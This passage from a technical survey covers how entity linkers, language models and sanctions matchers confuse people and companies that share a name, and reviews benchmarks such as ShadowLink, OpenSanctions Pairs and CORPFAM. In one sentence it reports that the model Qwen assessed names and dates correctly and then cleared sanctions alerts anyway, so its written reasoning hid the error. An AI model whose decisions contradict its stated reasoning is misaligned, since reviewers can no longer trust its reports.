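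Provatorova and colleagues searched for the entity's full name to make sure that a passage was about the right entity, then replaced it with the shared name. If John Smith and Paul Smith are both listed under "Smith", each becomes "Smith" in the text. This makes some passages more ambiguous than the originals.

A third group contains 904 entities that are rare but usually have a name to themselves. The table shows F1 for the eight linkers:

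| Linker | Shadow | Top | Rare, usually no namesake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| TagMe 2 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| WAT | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| GENRE | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| REL | 0.21 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| AGDISTIS/MAG | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| DBpedia Spotlight | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| FOX | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.49 |

GENRE, a neural model that writes out the title of the matching Wikipedia page, finds 93% of the rare entities but only 26% of the overshadowed ones, so rarity alone doesn't make an entity hard to link. The linkers also do badly on the Top half, where choosing the most popular entity with the name would always be right. Shared names therefore cause errors on both popular and overshadowed entities.

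To test how much the linkers use context, Provatorova and colleagues put each name into sentences that give no hint of its meaning, such as one saying only that something reminded the writer of it. A linker's answer for such a sentence is its default. On the Shadow half, REL repeated its default for 58.6% of the passages, and that default was wrong for 50.9%. AIDA, the best linker on this half, repeated its default for only 24.8%.

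Provatorova and colleagues conclude that the linkers rely too much on their priors. This fits REL and WAT well but doesn't explain most of AIDA's errors. For 39.3% of the Shadow passages, AIDA used the context but gave a wrong answer that differed from its default. That is about twice as many as it got wrong by repeating the default.

Two people who did a sample of the same task scored 0.95 on the Top half and 0.96 on the Shadow half, so the Shadow passages are not harder to understand. Their scores can't be compared directly with the linkers' because their task was easier. They only had to choose between two entities, and the researchers first removed the 15% of passages that either person found ambiguous.

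### Why ordinary tests hide the problem

Suppose 95% of the mentions in a test refer to the most famous bearer of the name. A linker that always chooses the famous one scores 0.95. A second linker that gets 96% of those mentions and 70% of the rest right is far better at telling namesakes apart, but it scores lower, at 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.947.

Real test sets come close to this. In *Select, Don't Train*, Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026) ran the names from nine test sets through Wikipedia's own search, without the surrounding text, to get lists of candidates. The first result also serves as a name-only baseline. It was the right page for 96.4% of the names in one set of Reddit posts and 74.4% in a standard set of news articles. The average over the six sets of ordinary text was 82%. On ShadowLink, the first result was right for 35.2% of the Top half and 6.4% of the Shadow half.

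Choosing the most popular meaning of a name works better in some fields than in others. *LELA* (Haffoudhi, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) reports tests on acronyms in which this choice was right for 53.2% of the acronyms in general text and 54.0% in biomedical text, but only 12.3% in scientific text.

A model that is worse with namesakes can also have the higher average accuracy, even when the average includes ShadowLink. In *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), the same three researchers compared a small model they had trained to score candidates one at a time with a larger model they had not trained, which reasons before it chooses. The trained model had slightly higher average accuracy across the nine sets (0.810 against 0.800) but lower accuracy on the Shadow half of ShadowLink (0.441 against 0.506).

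### NICE, an attempt at repair

Provatorova, Tedeschi and colleagues (2022), in *Focusing on Context is NICE*, built a linker that leaves out the popularity prior and combines three kinds of evidence from the context:

- A classifier predicts the three most likely types for the entity, such as person or place, and NICE discards candidates of any other type. To reduce the classifier's own bias towards famous entities, the researchers trained it further on 2 million examples in which the right answer was not the most popular one.
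- A neural model compares the passage with each candidate's description.
- NICE then links all the names and terms in the passage, starting with the one that has the fewest candidates. For each of the others, it favours candidates whose Wikipedia pages have many incoming links in common with those already chosen. Once it has linked "machine learning", for example, the scientist becomes a better candidate for "Michael Jordan" than the basketball player.

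The last kind of evidence counts for 70% of the final score and the comparison with the description for 30%.

| Linker | Shadow | Top | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENRE | 0.338 | 0.542 | 0.933 |
| REL | 0.315 | 0.705 | 0.833 |
| AIDA | 0.454 | 0.650 | 0.818 |
| Babelfy | 0.529 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| NICE | 0.583 | 0.772 | 0.804 |

NICE scores highest on both halves of ShadowLink, so ignoring popularity did not hurt it on the more common entities. But its scores on the two halves differ by 19 points, about the same gap as AIDA's. On the news articles, where the most popular entity is usually the right one, NICE scores 13 points below GENRE. Provatorova and colleagues think this is partly because they let NICE use ordinary terms such as "paper" as context on ShadowLink but not on the news articles. They also tuned its settings on equal numbers of Top and Shadow passages, where popularity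 is a much less useful clue than in ordinary news.

These scores are higher than those from 2021 partly because the test was easier. The researchers kept only passages for which their candidate generator had found the right entity, which left 491 Shadow and 614 Top passages. If they started with the same 904 of each, NICE would correctly link about 32% of all Shadow passages and 52% of all Top passages, which is no better than AIDA's result on the full test. NICE is better at choosing between candidates, but it can't link a passage correctly when the right entity is missing from the list.

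### Language models and shortlists

Polat and colleagues gave language models a shortlist of 16 candidates with descriptions and asked them to pick one or answer that none fits. The prompt told the models to ignore candidates that share the name but refer to something else. The shortlists came from three sources: Wikipedia's search; BM25, a word-matching method that also used the text around the name; and VERBALIZED, a neural retriever trained for entity linking. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini:

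| Source of shortlist | Shadow, F1 | Top, F1 | Shadow, right entity on shortlist | Top, right entity on shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia search | 0.597 | 0.796 | 82.5% | 93.6% |
| BM25 | 0.748 | 0.868 | 84.0% | 92.6% |
| VERBALIZED | 0.838 | 0.848 | 95.4% | 89.6% |

With the best shortlist, the gap between the halves has almost disappeared, and the Shadow score is more than twice the best from 2021. The comparison with 2021 is rough because Polat and colleagues used a version of ShadowLink with a fixed vocabulary of entities.

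The nearly equal scores in the last row are partly a coincidence. VERBALIZED finds more of the right entities for the Shadow half than for the Top half, which makes up for the language model's higher error rate when the right answer is the less common namesake. When the right entity is on the shortlist, the model picks it about 88% of the time on the Shadow half and 95% on the Top half. With Wikipedia's search, the figures are about 72% and 85%. These percentages are approximate because they treat F1 as accuracy.

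The other candidates on the list also affect the model's score. BM25 and Wikipedia's search find the right entity about equally often, but the model's Shadow score is 15 points higher with BM25. Polat and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia's search returns vaguer candidates, including disambiguation pages. They also found mistakes that a different shortlist might not prevent. In several football match reports, the model linked "England" to the country although the national team was on the list.

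When the right entity was not among the candidates, GPT-5.4-mini answered that none of them fitted in only 45% of cases with BM25 and 29% with Wikipedia's search, averaged over all nine test sets. In the other cases, it chose a wrong candidate.

Haffoudhi and colleagues found a larger gap between the halves when they used the shortlist of candidates supplied with the benchmark. A 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, which reasoned about each passage ten times and took a majority vote, had an accuracy of 0.506 on the Shadow half and 0.678 on the Top half. The shortlist probably explains much of the difference from the results of Polat and colleagues, whose model gained 24 points on the Shadow half when only the shortlist changed. For small models trained on ordinary Wikipedia text, reasoning rarely worked better than simpler ways of choosing a candidate. The ShadowLink benchmark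 was one of the exceptions, presumably because a linker that has learned which meaning is usual needs to reconsider it there.

### Search agents

Entity linkers start from a passage with enough context, but search agent users often leave out the detail that would identify the person or thing they mean. The agent then has to detect the ambiguity and ask the user which one they meant.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with DiscoBench, a set of 211 mostly Chinese questions that need several searches. The questions contain 463 ambiguous or faulty points. At 176 of them, more than one entity fits the description, though the entities don't necessarily share a name. The agent can ask a simulated user, who supplies a clue.

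The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly. On average, it asked for clarification 0.84 times per question, although each question had 2.2 points that needed it. Claude Opus 4.7 asked 0.58 times and answered 39.8% correctly. When the models did ask, they usually asked about the right thing, so the main problem was their failure to recognise that they needed to ask. Many kept searching instead, which Tao and colleagues found often did worse than guessing. An explicit warning about ambiguity raised the average accuracy of ten models only from 28.6% to 33.7%. These models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

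*InteractComp* (2025) is a similar test whose questions describe an entity using only attributes it shares with a more popular one. An agent that answers without asking for clarification is therefore likely to name the more popular entity.

A language model can also introduce the bias before the search begins. Some systems use a model to add text to a query, such as a guess at the answer. *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries* (2025) reports evidence that this favours documents about the most popular meaning of an ambiguous query. The exception was a method that rewrites the question without guessing the answer. It improved word-based search for both popular and unpopular meanings.

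A simple precaution is to check whether a name is ambiguous before collecting material about a person. *mimeo* (2026) describes a program that collects an expert's public work and turns it into instructions for AI agents. The program first runs one web search and asks a language model whether the name could refer to several notable people. If so, the user chooses one, or the program stops if no user is present. This prevents it from merging an economist with a basketball coach of the same name, but only if the model recognises that the name is ambiguous.

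### The case of Ashley MacIsaac

In December 2025, a Canadian First Nation cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after seeing an AI-generated Google search summary about him. The Canadian Press (2025) reported in *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* that the summary included false claims that he had been convicted of sexual assault and other crimes and was on the national sex offender registry. MacIsaac said the text came from articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. The First Nation apologised to him.

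Google said its features sometimes misinterpret web content or miss context, as quoted in the National Post's *Ashley MacIsaac sues Google for $1.5M over AI Overview sex-crime mixup* (2026). MacIsaac sued for $1.5 million in February 2026 but ended the case on July 29, as Powless (2026) reported in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*.

The error is consistent with a popularity prior, since it attached facts about a little-known man to a famous one. But Google's explanation is too general to show whether the search or the language model caused it. The reports also mention only a shared surname, so comparing full names might have prevented the mistake.

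## People on sanctions lists who share a name

Pakistan's list of proscribed persons includes two men called Khalid Mehmood. One has an address in Lahore and the other in Attock, and they have different fathers and national identity numbers. In *OpenSanctions Pairs*, Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) ran the two entries through a matcher that had been in everyday use at OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines public sanctions lists and similar records into one database. The matcher gave the pair a score of 0.98 out of 1, meaning it classified them as the same man.

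Banks have to check every customer against sanctions lists. The check starts with a name search, which raises an alert whenever a customer's name resembles a listed one. Almost all of these alerts are false, because many listed people have common given names and several aliases (Huyut, 2026, *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*). An analyst compares the customer's name and date of birth with the list entry, then either clears the alert or escalates it to an investigator. Clearing a listed person by mistake breaches sanctions, while escalating a namesake takes up the investigator's time and can hold up an innocent customer.

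### The pairs left after the name search

The dataset that Smith and colleagues released contains 755,540 labelled pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions. The records describe people, companies, ships and political posts. OpenSanctions analysts judged about two-thirds of the pairs between 2021 and 2025 while merging duplicates, and software labelled the rest. Overall, 76.9% of the pairs are positive.

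The negatives are hard because blocking removed the easy ones before the analysts saw them. It kept only pairs of records with overlapping fragments of names or a shared identifier, such as a passport or phone number. The remaining pairs look alike whether or not they match. On average, the two records share 4.71 fields in a positive pair and 3.73 in a negative pair. Half of the records also have five or fewer fields filled in, so there is often little besides the name to compare.

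Smith and colleagues don't count how many of the negatives have identical names, and they ran no name-only baseline. It is therefore unclear how many of the errors below involve people with the same name, like the two Khalid Mehmoods, and how many involve people whose names are only similar.

### A high F1 with few rejections

The OpenSanctions matcher is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted evidence and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1, although Smith and colleagues call it rule-based. Its 18 features measure the similarity of names and compare dates, identifiers and personal details. It classifies any pair that scores at least 0.15 as a match. Smith and colleagues compared it with language models, which received both records and a written instruction but no training on the task.

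The table shows some of the results. Specificity and the last two columns are calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers that Smith and colleagues report.

| Matcher | F1 | Recall | Specificity | False matches per 1,000 pairs | Missed matches per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.870 | 1.00 | 0% | 231 | 0 |
| OpenSanctions matcher | 0.913 | 0.99 | 38% | 141 | 4 |
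| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.927 | 0.99 | 51% | 116 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.952 | 0.99 | 71% | 68 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.955 | 0.92 | 97% | 6 | 61 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.985 | 0.99 | 94% | 13 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.990 | 0.99 | 96% | 9 | 7 |

The OpenSanctions matcher's F1 of 0.913 is only slightly above the 0.870 that answering yes to every pair would score, and the matcher accepts 62% of the negatives. Smith and colleagues attribute this to a deliberate preference for catching every possible match and leaving analysts to reject the false ones. That policy is sensible when a person checks each result, but a program that merged the records automatically would combine most of the look-alikes in this dataset. A higher threshold would reject more of them, but not the two Khalid Mehmoods, whose score is close to the maximum.

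GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.5 are less than half a point apart on F1 but make opposite mistakes. GPT-5 Nano produces eleven times as many false matches, while Claude Opus 4.5 misses nearly eight times as many true ones. F1 alone gives no reason to prefer either model, although a bank and a registry might each strongly prefer a different one.

F1 also hides most of the effect of changing the prompt. Smith and colleagues used a program that searches for better instructions and describe its gains as minor. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, F1 rose from 0.941 to 0.959. But with the new prompt, the model went from accepting too many matches to rejecting too many. Its precision and recall imply that its specificity rose from 63% to about 94%, while the share of true matches it missed rose from 1.3% to 6.0%.

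The original prompt told the models to look for conflicts between the records, to answer yes if they found none, and not to treat a missing field as evidence of a difference. If the entries for the two Khalid Mehmoods had lacked their identity numbers, addresses and fathers' names, a model that followed these instructions would have had to call them the same person. Answering yes by default is usually right on a test where 77% of pairs match.

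True matches are much rarer among real alerts than in the test. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 alerts are true matches (an invented figure) and that each matcher rejects the same share of negatives as in the test. The OpenSanctions matcher would pass on about 6,150 false alerts, GPT-5 Nano 2,940, GPT-4o 390 and Claude Opus 4.5 260. GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.5 both had F1 scores of about 0.95 in the test, but these would fall to 0.007 and 0.066, respectively. Claude Opus 4.5 would pass on the fewest false alerts, but it would also be the most likely of the four to miss a listed person.

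Smith and colleagues conclude that pairwise matching is approaching a practical ceiling. This seems right for the best models, at least on this dataset. The newest model dates from late 2025. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the analysts' labels. However, most of the records are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

### Pairs that are positive by construction

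The software labelled 254,242 pairs, about a third of the total, without an analyst reviewing them. When an analyst merges two records of a politician, the software also merges the records that link the politician to the same post. All of these extra pairs are positive.

The extra positive pairs raise F1 most for matchers that accept too many pairs, because they add true positives while false positives stay the same. Smith and colleagues, however, write that the extra pairs raise every matcher's F1 equally and don't change the ranking. If the matchers accept all the extra pairs, removing them lowers the F1 of the OpenSanctions matcher from 0.913 to about 0.86 and that of GPT-4o from 0.990 to about 0.98, so the gap grows from under 8 points to more than 12. The F1 of a matcher that accepts every pair falls to 0.79, and specificity doesn't change for any matcher.

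The ranking could also change if some matchers handle the extra pairs worse than others. Claude Opus 4.5 misses 61 true matches per 1,000 pairs. If most of those misses are links between politicians and posts, it is well ahead of GPT-5 Nano on the pairs that analysts judged, but it remains almost level with GPT-5 Nano if none are. Smith and colleagues publish each pair's type with the data, so anyone can score the types separately.

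Separate scores for each type would be useful even without the extra pairs, because a matcher that answers yes to every pair gets a different F1 on each type. About 71% of the pairs of people are positive, so it would get 0.83 on them. For companies and other organisations, 51% are positive and it would get 0.67.

### Two records from the same list

In this dataset, whether two records share a source is a strong clue to whether they match. Smith and colleagues report that 64.7% of all pairs, and 82.0% of the positives, combine records with no source in common. These figures imply that only about 12,300 of the 174,391 negatives combine such records. The other 93% of negatives share a source, like the two Khalid Mehmoods, who are both on one Pakistani list.

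A program could therefore do well without looking at names, dates or identity numbers:

| Rule | Precision | Recall | F1 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0% |
| OpenSanctions matcher | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 38% |
| Yes if the records have no source in common | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 93% |

The last rule has a balanced accuracy of about 0.87, compared with 0.69 for the OpenSanctions matcher. The rule would score lower without the pairs that the software labelled, but it would still find at least 68% of the positives that analysts judged, and its specificity would be the same.

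A single sanctions list, like a single knowledge graph, seldom contains the same person twice, so an analyst merging lists can reasonably assume that two records from the same list describe different people. This clue is useless in customer screening, because one record always comes from the bank and the other from a list. A matcher that had learned to tell namesakes apart this way would treat every customer who shares a name with someone on the list as a match.

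As with the graph benchmarks, the risk is greatest for matchers trained on the pairs, and here each record has a field listing its sources. Removing that field would help, but the format of an identity number or address can also reveal where a record came from. A safer check is to report results separately for pairs from different sources, which include about 12,300 negatives, enough for a test.

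### Huyut's test on synthetic customers

Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, tested whether language models could clear alerts in place of an analyst. Turkish banks must keep their main computer systems in the country and can send personal data abroad only under strict conditions, so Huyut used open models that a bank could run itself.

The watch list had 7,103 entries from the British and European Union sanctions lists, all people with a recorded date of birth. Huyut then generated 12,200 customers, 1,200 of whom were listed people. Half of the 1,200 had the right date of birth, and half had a small error in it, such as a swapped day and month. Their names appeared in six forms, including aliases, typing errors and Turkish spellings, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman.

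The other 11,000 customers were innocent, and they tested different abilities:

- Namesakes had a listed person's name, in one of the same six forms, but a date of birth at least five years from any on the list entry.
- Near-name customers had a listed person's date of birth and a similar but different family name.
- The general population had common Turkish names or recombined names from the list, with random dates.

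A conventional name search raised 5,823 alerts. The bank's written policy allowed an alert to be cleared only if the date of birth clearly conflicted with every listed date or the name was clearly different. Small date errors and spelling variants were not enough to clear an alert.

Huyut compared the models with simple rules. Escalating every alert, as a name-only matcher would, sent 135.5 innocent customers per 1,000 screened to an investigator. A rule that applied the policy on dates cut this to 24.4, since comparing two dates was enough to clear any namesake. It could not clear near-name customers, because their dates agreed with the list and their names were already similar enough to raise an alert. Another rule, which escalated only exact matches on date of birth, saved no more work and missed 49% of the listed people.

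The table gives the results for the policy rule and the models. The right-hand columns count misses among the listed people whose own list entry had raised an alert, before and after Huyut removed some faulty customers. (Some of the counts follow from the published percentages.)

| Method | Innocent customers escalated per 1,000 screened | Missed, all customers (of 1,117) | Missed, faulty customers removed (of 1,097) |
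|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 135.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy rule | 24.4 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 16.9 | 21 | 21 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 7.0 | 25 | 24 |
| Gemma-4-31b | 0.6 | 17 | 17 |

The policy rule cleared 1,355 of the 1,653 innocent customers with an alert just by comparing dates, and sent the other 298 to an investigator. Gemma sent only 7. Nearly all of the models' advantage comes from the near-name customers, because the models could judge that two similar family names were different. They could not improve on the rule for namesakes.

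### How 21 customers reversed the result

Huyut fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models on the study data. The main safety test checked whether each model's miss rate for listed people was at most 2 percentage points higher than the policy rule's. A model passed if the entire 95% confidence interval for the difference was below 2 points. All three models passed, with differences from −0.3 to +0.4 points and a highest upper bound of +1.7.

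The rule itself should have missed nobody, however. It cleared people only when their date of birth conflicted with the list, and no listed customer was supposed to have a conflicting date. Huyut traced every miss to one fault in the program that generated the customers. To create a small error, the program sometimes changed one digit of the day. If the result was not a usable day, it used the 18th instead. A listed person born on the 30th could thus become a customer born on the 18th, which the policy treats as a conflict.

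The fault affected 21 listed customers, 20 of whom had raised an alert on their own entry. The rule followed the policy and cleared all 20, and the test counted each as a missed listed person. DeepSeek and Gemma escalated all 20, and Qwen escalated 19. The models' scores improved relative to the rule's because the models ignored a conflict that they should have acted on under the policy.

Without the customers affected by the fault, the rule missed nobody and the models missed 1.6% to 2.2% of the listed customers. The upper bounds on the difference rose to between +2.5 and +3.2 points, above the 2-point safety margin, so none of the models passed. The lower bounds were all above zero, which is good evidence that the models were less safe than the rule on this data. The fault affected less than 2% of the listed customers, but it could decide the result because the margin was so small.

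A smaller pilot had already included two faulty customers, and the rule missed 1.8% of listed people there when it should have missed none. Huyut did not investigate at the time, but now recommends that researchers trace any error made by a supposedly perfect rule before they start the main experiment. The same check would suit other benchmarks whose labels come from a program. For example, a name comparison should accept every pair in a set where all pairs supposedly share a name.

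The rule's perfect score is weaker evidence that it would be safe to use in a bank. The corrected data contain no listed person with a seriously wrong date of birth, so a rule that relies on dates cannot fail. Real lists contain errors, and a person who wants to avoid sanctions can give a false date. The test also left out list entries without a date of birth. For two people like the Khalid Mehmoods, whose records show no dates, the rule would have had to escalate the alert.

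### Why the models missed listed people

The three models failed for different reasons. Huyut asked each of them to assess the name and the date before giving its decision, which made it possible to sort the misses:

| Model | Missed | Called the date a conflict | Called the name different | Cleared against its own assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
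| Gemma-4-31b | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

DeepSeek violated the policy by treating small errors in a date as conflicts. Smith and colleagues had also seen language models make this mistake on OpenSanctions data. Gemma often took a changed word order or a typing error for a different name. It cleared the most innocent customers, but it was also the most inclined to clear listed people because of differences in their names. Qwen usually assessed both the name and the date correctly and then cleared the alert anyway, so a reviewer who read only its reasoning would not have found the error.

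Huyut proposes comparing the dates with ordinary code and using the model only for the name. A second piece of code could catch decisions that contradict the model's assessment. Judging from the table, these two checks could prevent up to 18 of DeepSeek's misses, 23 of Qwen's and 6 of Gemma's. Huyut did not test the combination, and a model given only names might assess them differently.

Human reviewers would need to check a sample of the alerts that Gemma clears based on the name. Huyut argues that reviewers should concentrate on all cleared alerts, because an investigator will look at the escalated ones anyway.

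The first step missed more listed people than the second. The name search failed to flag the right entry for 83 of the 1,200, including 31% of those with a Turkish spelling of an Arabic name. A second search, which compared names as vectors and could use the original script, reduced the total to about 61. A bank that tightened its name search to exclude namesakes would miss more listed people.

### TransUnion's name-only alerts

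The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) describes a screening service that compared only names. Starting in 2002, the credit bureau TransUnion sold businesses an addition to its credit reports that checked a consumer's first and last names against the Treasury Department's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. If both names matched, the report carried an alert.

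In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez and his wife went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, to buy a car. After they agreed on a price, the dealer ran a credit check, and a salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him the car because his name was on a "terrorist list". His wife bought it in her own name. Ramirez later cancelled a trip to Mexico.

The dealer already had evidence that the alert was wrong. According to the appeals court's opinion, which TransUnion (2020) attached to its petition to the Supreme Court, the report gave Ramirez's year of birth as 1976. It also listed the two men he supposedly matched, Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre, born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera, born in the 1960s. Comparing the years would have ruled out both men. Sanctions alerts were the only information TransUnion matched by name alone. Before adding tax liens and bankruptcies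 to a report, it compared a second detail, such as an address or date of birth.

TransUnion had reason to know about the problem. In an earlier case, which Justice Clarence Thomas recounts in his dissent, the service had matched Sandra Jean Cortez, born in 1944, with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. Cortez sued in 2005 and won, and the jury added a handwritten note urging the company to overhaul its practices. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2010 and called the failure to compare available birth dates "reprehensible". That year, Treasury officials also warned TransUnion that a service without basic checks could harm innocent people.

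The company responded by changing "match" to "potential match" and by requiring names to be identical instead of similar. It still did not compare birth dates. The stricter name rule reduced the false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%, or a specificity of 99.5%. If that rate applies to everyone checked, the rule still produces 5,000 false alerts per million people. TransUnion could not show that a single alert had ever been correct, so the precision may have been zero.

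This specificity is higher than the 96% that GPT-4o achieved on the OpenSanctions pairs, but the two figures were measured on different kinds of negatives. Most American consumers have names unlike any on the list, so a name comparison easily rejects them. The OpenSanctions negatives are those left after a name search has removed such people. Ramirez would have been one of these harder cases, and the service got all of them wrong because it flagged anyone whose first and last names were on the list.

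Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people flagged by TransUnion who had asked for their credit reports in the first seven months of 2011. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which the appeals court reduced to about $40 million. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment by five votes to four. It held that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to potential creditors during those months had suffered the kind of harm required to sue over the false alerts. It compared the other 6,332 files to a defamatory letter left in a desk drawer, because they had not been sent to creditors in that period.

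TransUnion had argued that "potential match" was not technically false. The majority rejected this for the 1,853, because being labelled a potential terrorist does much the same harm as being labelled a terrorist. The Court was deciding who could sue, and both sides had assumed for that purpose that TransUnion's procedures broke the law. It therefore did not decide how much a company must check beyond the name.

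## Companies that belong together under different names

A subsidiary and its parent are separate legal entities, so merging their records into one would be a mistake. But a buyer has to link the two records to total its spending with the whole group, and a bank has to link them to add up what the group owes. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) introduces CORPFAM, a benchmark for this task. A positive pair in CORPFAM is a company and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of its group, rather than two records of the same entity.

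Many subsidiaries carry the parent's name, so a program can use names as a shortcut to find them without any information about ownership. It fails on Blue Aerospace LLC, which belongs to HEICO Corp. Hard positives in knowledge graphs also have different names, but their triples often show that they match. The supplier records of two related companies may contain no evidence of the link.

### Three groups of pairs

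Companies that sell to the US government register on a federal website, SAM.gov, where they receive an identifier and name their ultimate parent. The government's public contract data include both. Gupta processed all 6,638,350 contract records for the 2025 fiscal year, which cover 104,459 entities.

About 86% of the entities that listed a parent listed themselves, which is the correct way to register a company that has no parent. These entries would have paired records with themselves, so Gupta dropped them, leaving 14,288 links. Gupta then removed 572 links that looked like registry errors or joined suppliers to governments, which left 13,716 positive pairs.

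Each positive pair comes with three negatives, each of which pairs a company with the parent of a different family. Some of these parents are random, some share a distinctive word with the company's name, and some come from the same block, as they would in a working system. The benchmark has 54,864 pairs from 10,307 families. Each family appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets, so a model can't score well by memorizing families.

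Gupta sorts the pairs by how visible the link is in the names, ignoring case, punctuation and common business words such as "Inc", "Holdings" and "Services".

| Names | Positive pairs | Share of all positives | Share of the group's test pairs that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 7,541 | 55.0% | 97.3% |
| Share a distinctive word | 2,953 | 21.5% | 10.2% |
| Share no distinctive word | 3,222 | 23.5% | 16.9% |

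The border between the first two groups is less certain than it looks in the table. Gupta also reports that 4,850 of the original 14,288 links, about a third, had identical names, and removing links can't raise that number to 7,541. The counts probably differ because endings such as "Inc" were treated differently.

Companies with identical names nearly always belong to the same family in this data. The 97.3% in the table implies that only about 40 of the 8,229 test negatives share a name. CORPFAM is therefore a poor test of whether a matcher can separate unrelated companies that share a name. It is a much better test of whether a matcher misses links because the names differ.

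### Recall for each group

Gupta ran five matchers that use only the names. One accepts identical names, one counts shared distinctive words, and one compares the order of the letters. A fourth breaks the names into three-letter fragments and gives rare fragments more weight. The fifth uses MiniLM, the small encoder that HELEA's retriever is also based on.

| Matcher | Precision | Recall, identical names | Recall, shared word | Recall, no shared word |
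|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical names | 0.973 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shared words | 0.918 | 99.2% | 43.5% | 0.0% |
| Letter order | 0.947 | 100.0% | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Three-letter fragments | 0.896 | 100.0% | 49.9% | 4.2% |
| MiniLM | 0.886 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 4.7% |
| Always yes | 0.250 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The paper's headline figures (100.0%, 49.9% and 4.2%) are for the matcher that uses three-letter fragments. It is the best only among the four matchers that compare spelling, although Gupta calls it the best matcher. MiniLM finds more links in both of the harder groups, at slightly lower precision. Both find fewer than one in 20 of the links between names that share no word.

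The three-letter matcher finds every link in the first group, half in the second and one in 24 in the third. A single score for all the pairs would not show these differences. The matcher's overall F1 is 0.768 and its overall recall is 0.673, or about two links in three.

The overall F1 could also rise substantially without any progress on the third group. Accepting only identical names gives an F1 of about 0.70. A matcher that found every link in the first two groups but none in the third, and made no false matches, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.765, for an F1 of 0.87.

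Counting links also gives a small supplier the same weight as a large one. The top 1% of links account for 77.4% of the contract money. When Gupta weighted each link by its contract value, the three-letter matcher's recall fell from 67.3% to 60.1%.

### Why F1 misleads within each group

An obvious alternative would be to report F1 for each group. But the share of positives runs from 10.2% to 97.3%, so the always-yes floor is completely different in each one:

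| | Identical names | Shared word | No shared word |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 from always answering yes | 0.986 | 0.185 | 0.290 |
| F1 of the three-letter matcher | 0.987 | 0.563 | 0.080 |

The matcher's F1 is highest in the first group, but it is only 0.001 above the floor there. The matcher improves on the floor by more in the second group, although its F1 is much lower.

The negatives also differ in difficulty. A negative chosen because it shares a distinctive word can't be in the third group, while a random negative nearly always is. The three-letter matcher accepts 4.6% of the negatives chosen for a shared word and almost none of the random ones. The third group, which has the hardest positives, therefore has the easiest negatives, so its precision looks better than it would be in practice.

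Gupta reports recall instead, because it depends only on the positives in each group. A matcher that always answers yes would get 100% recall in every group, so the paper also reports precision for the whole test.

Recall still depends on the decision threshold. For each matcher, Gupta chose the threshold with the highest F1 on all the validation pairs, where more than half of the positives have identical names. A lower threshold would find more of the links between companies whose names share no word, but it would also produce more false matches.

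A matcher that answers no to almost everything scores below the always-yes floor, even if it gives true links higher scores than false ones. Qwen did this with names in Malayalam script. So although every matcher scores below the floor in the third group, which Gupta calls the cleanest statement of the negative result, their scores may still separate true links from false ones. An AUROC for each group of company pairs would show how well they do, but the paper doesn't include one.

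The 4.2% figure may be unstable. Gupta also built a version of the benchmark without the 572 removals. This version has 397 more links in the third group, and the best recall for that group fell to 0.9%. Even if all 397 links had been in the test set and the matcher had missed every one, recall would have fallen only to about 2.6%. The new threshold or the new split into training and test sets must therefore have contributed. Recall is very low in both versions, though, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure.

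### How missing addresses gave away the answer

The contract data include an address and phone number for each company that receives a contract. Many parents only own other companies and never sell to the government. Of the 10,307 parents in CORPFAM, 94.1% don't appear as recipients, so the data contain no address for them.

In an early version of the benchmark, Gupta made negatives by pairing two subsidiaries from different families. Both companies had received contracts, so both had addresses. In most positive pairs, one company was a parent without an address. A model trained on this data could identify most of the positives just by checking whether an address was missing.

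One model reached an F1 of 0.88 on the pairs whose names share no word, but it had only learned to distinguish parents from subsidiaries and had learned nothing about which parent owned which subsidiary. At the time, the score looked like the paper's main positive result.

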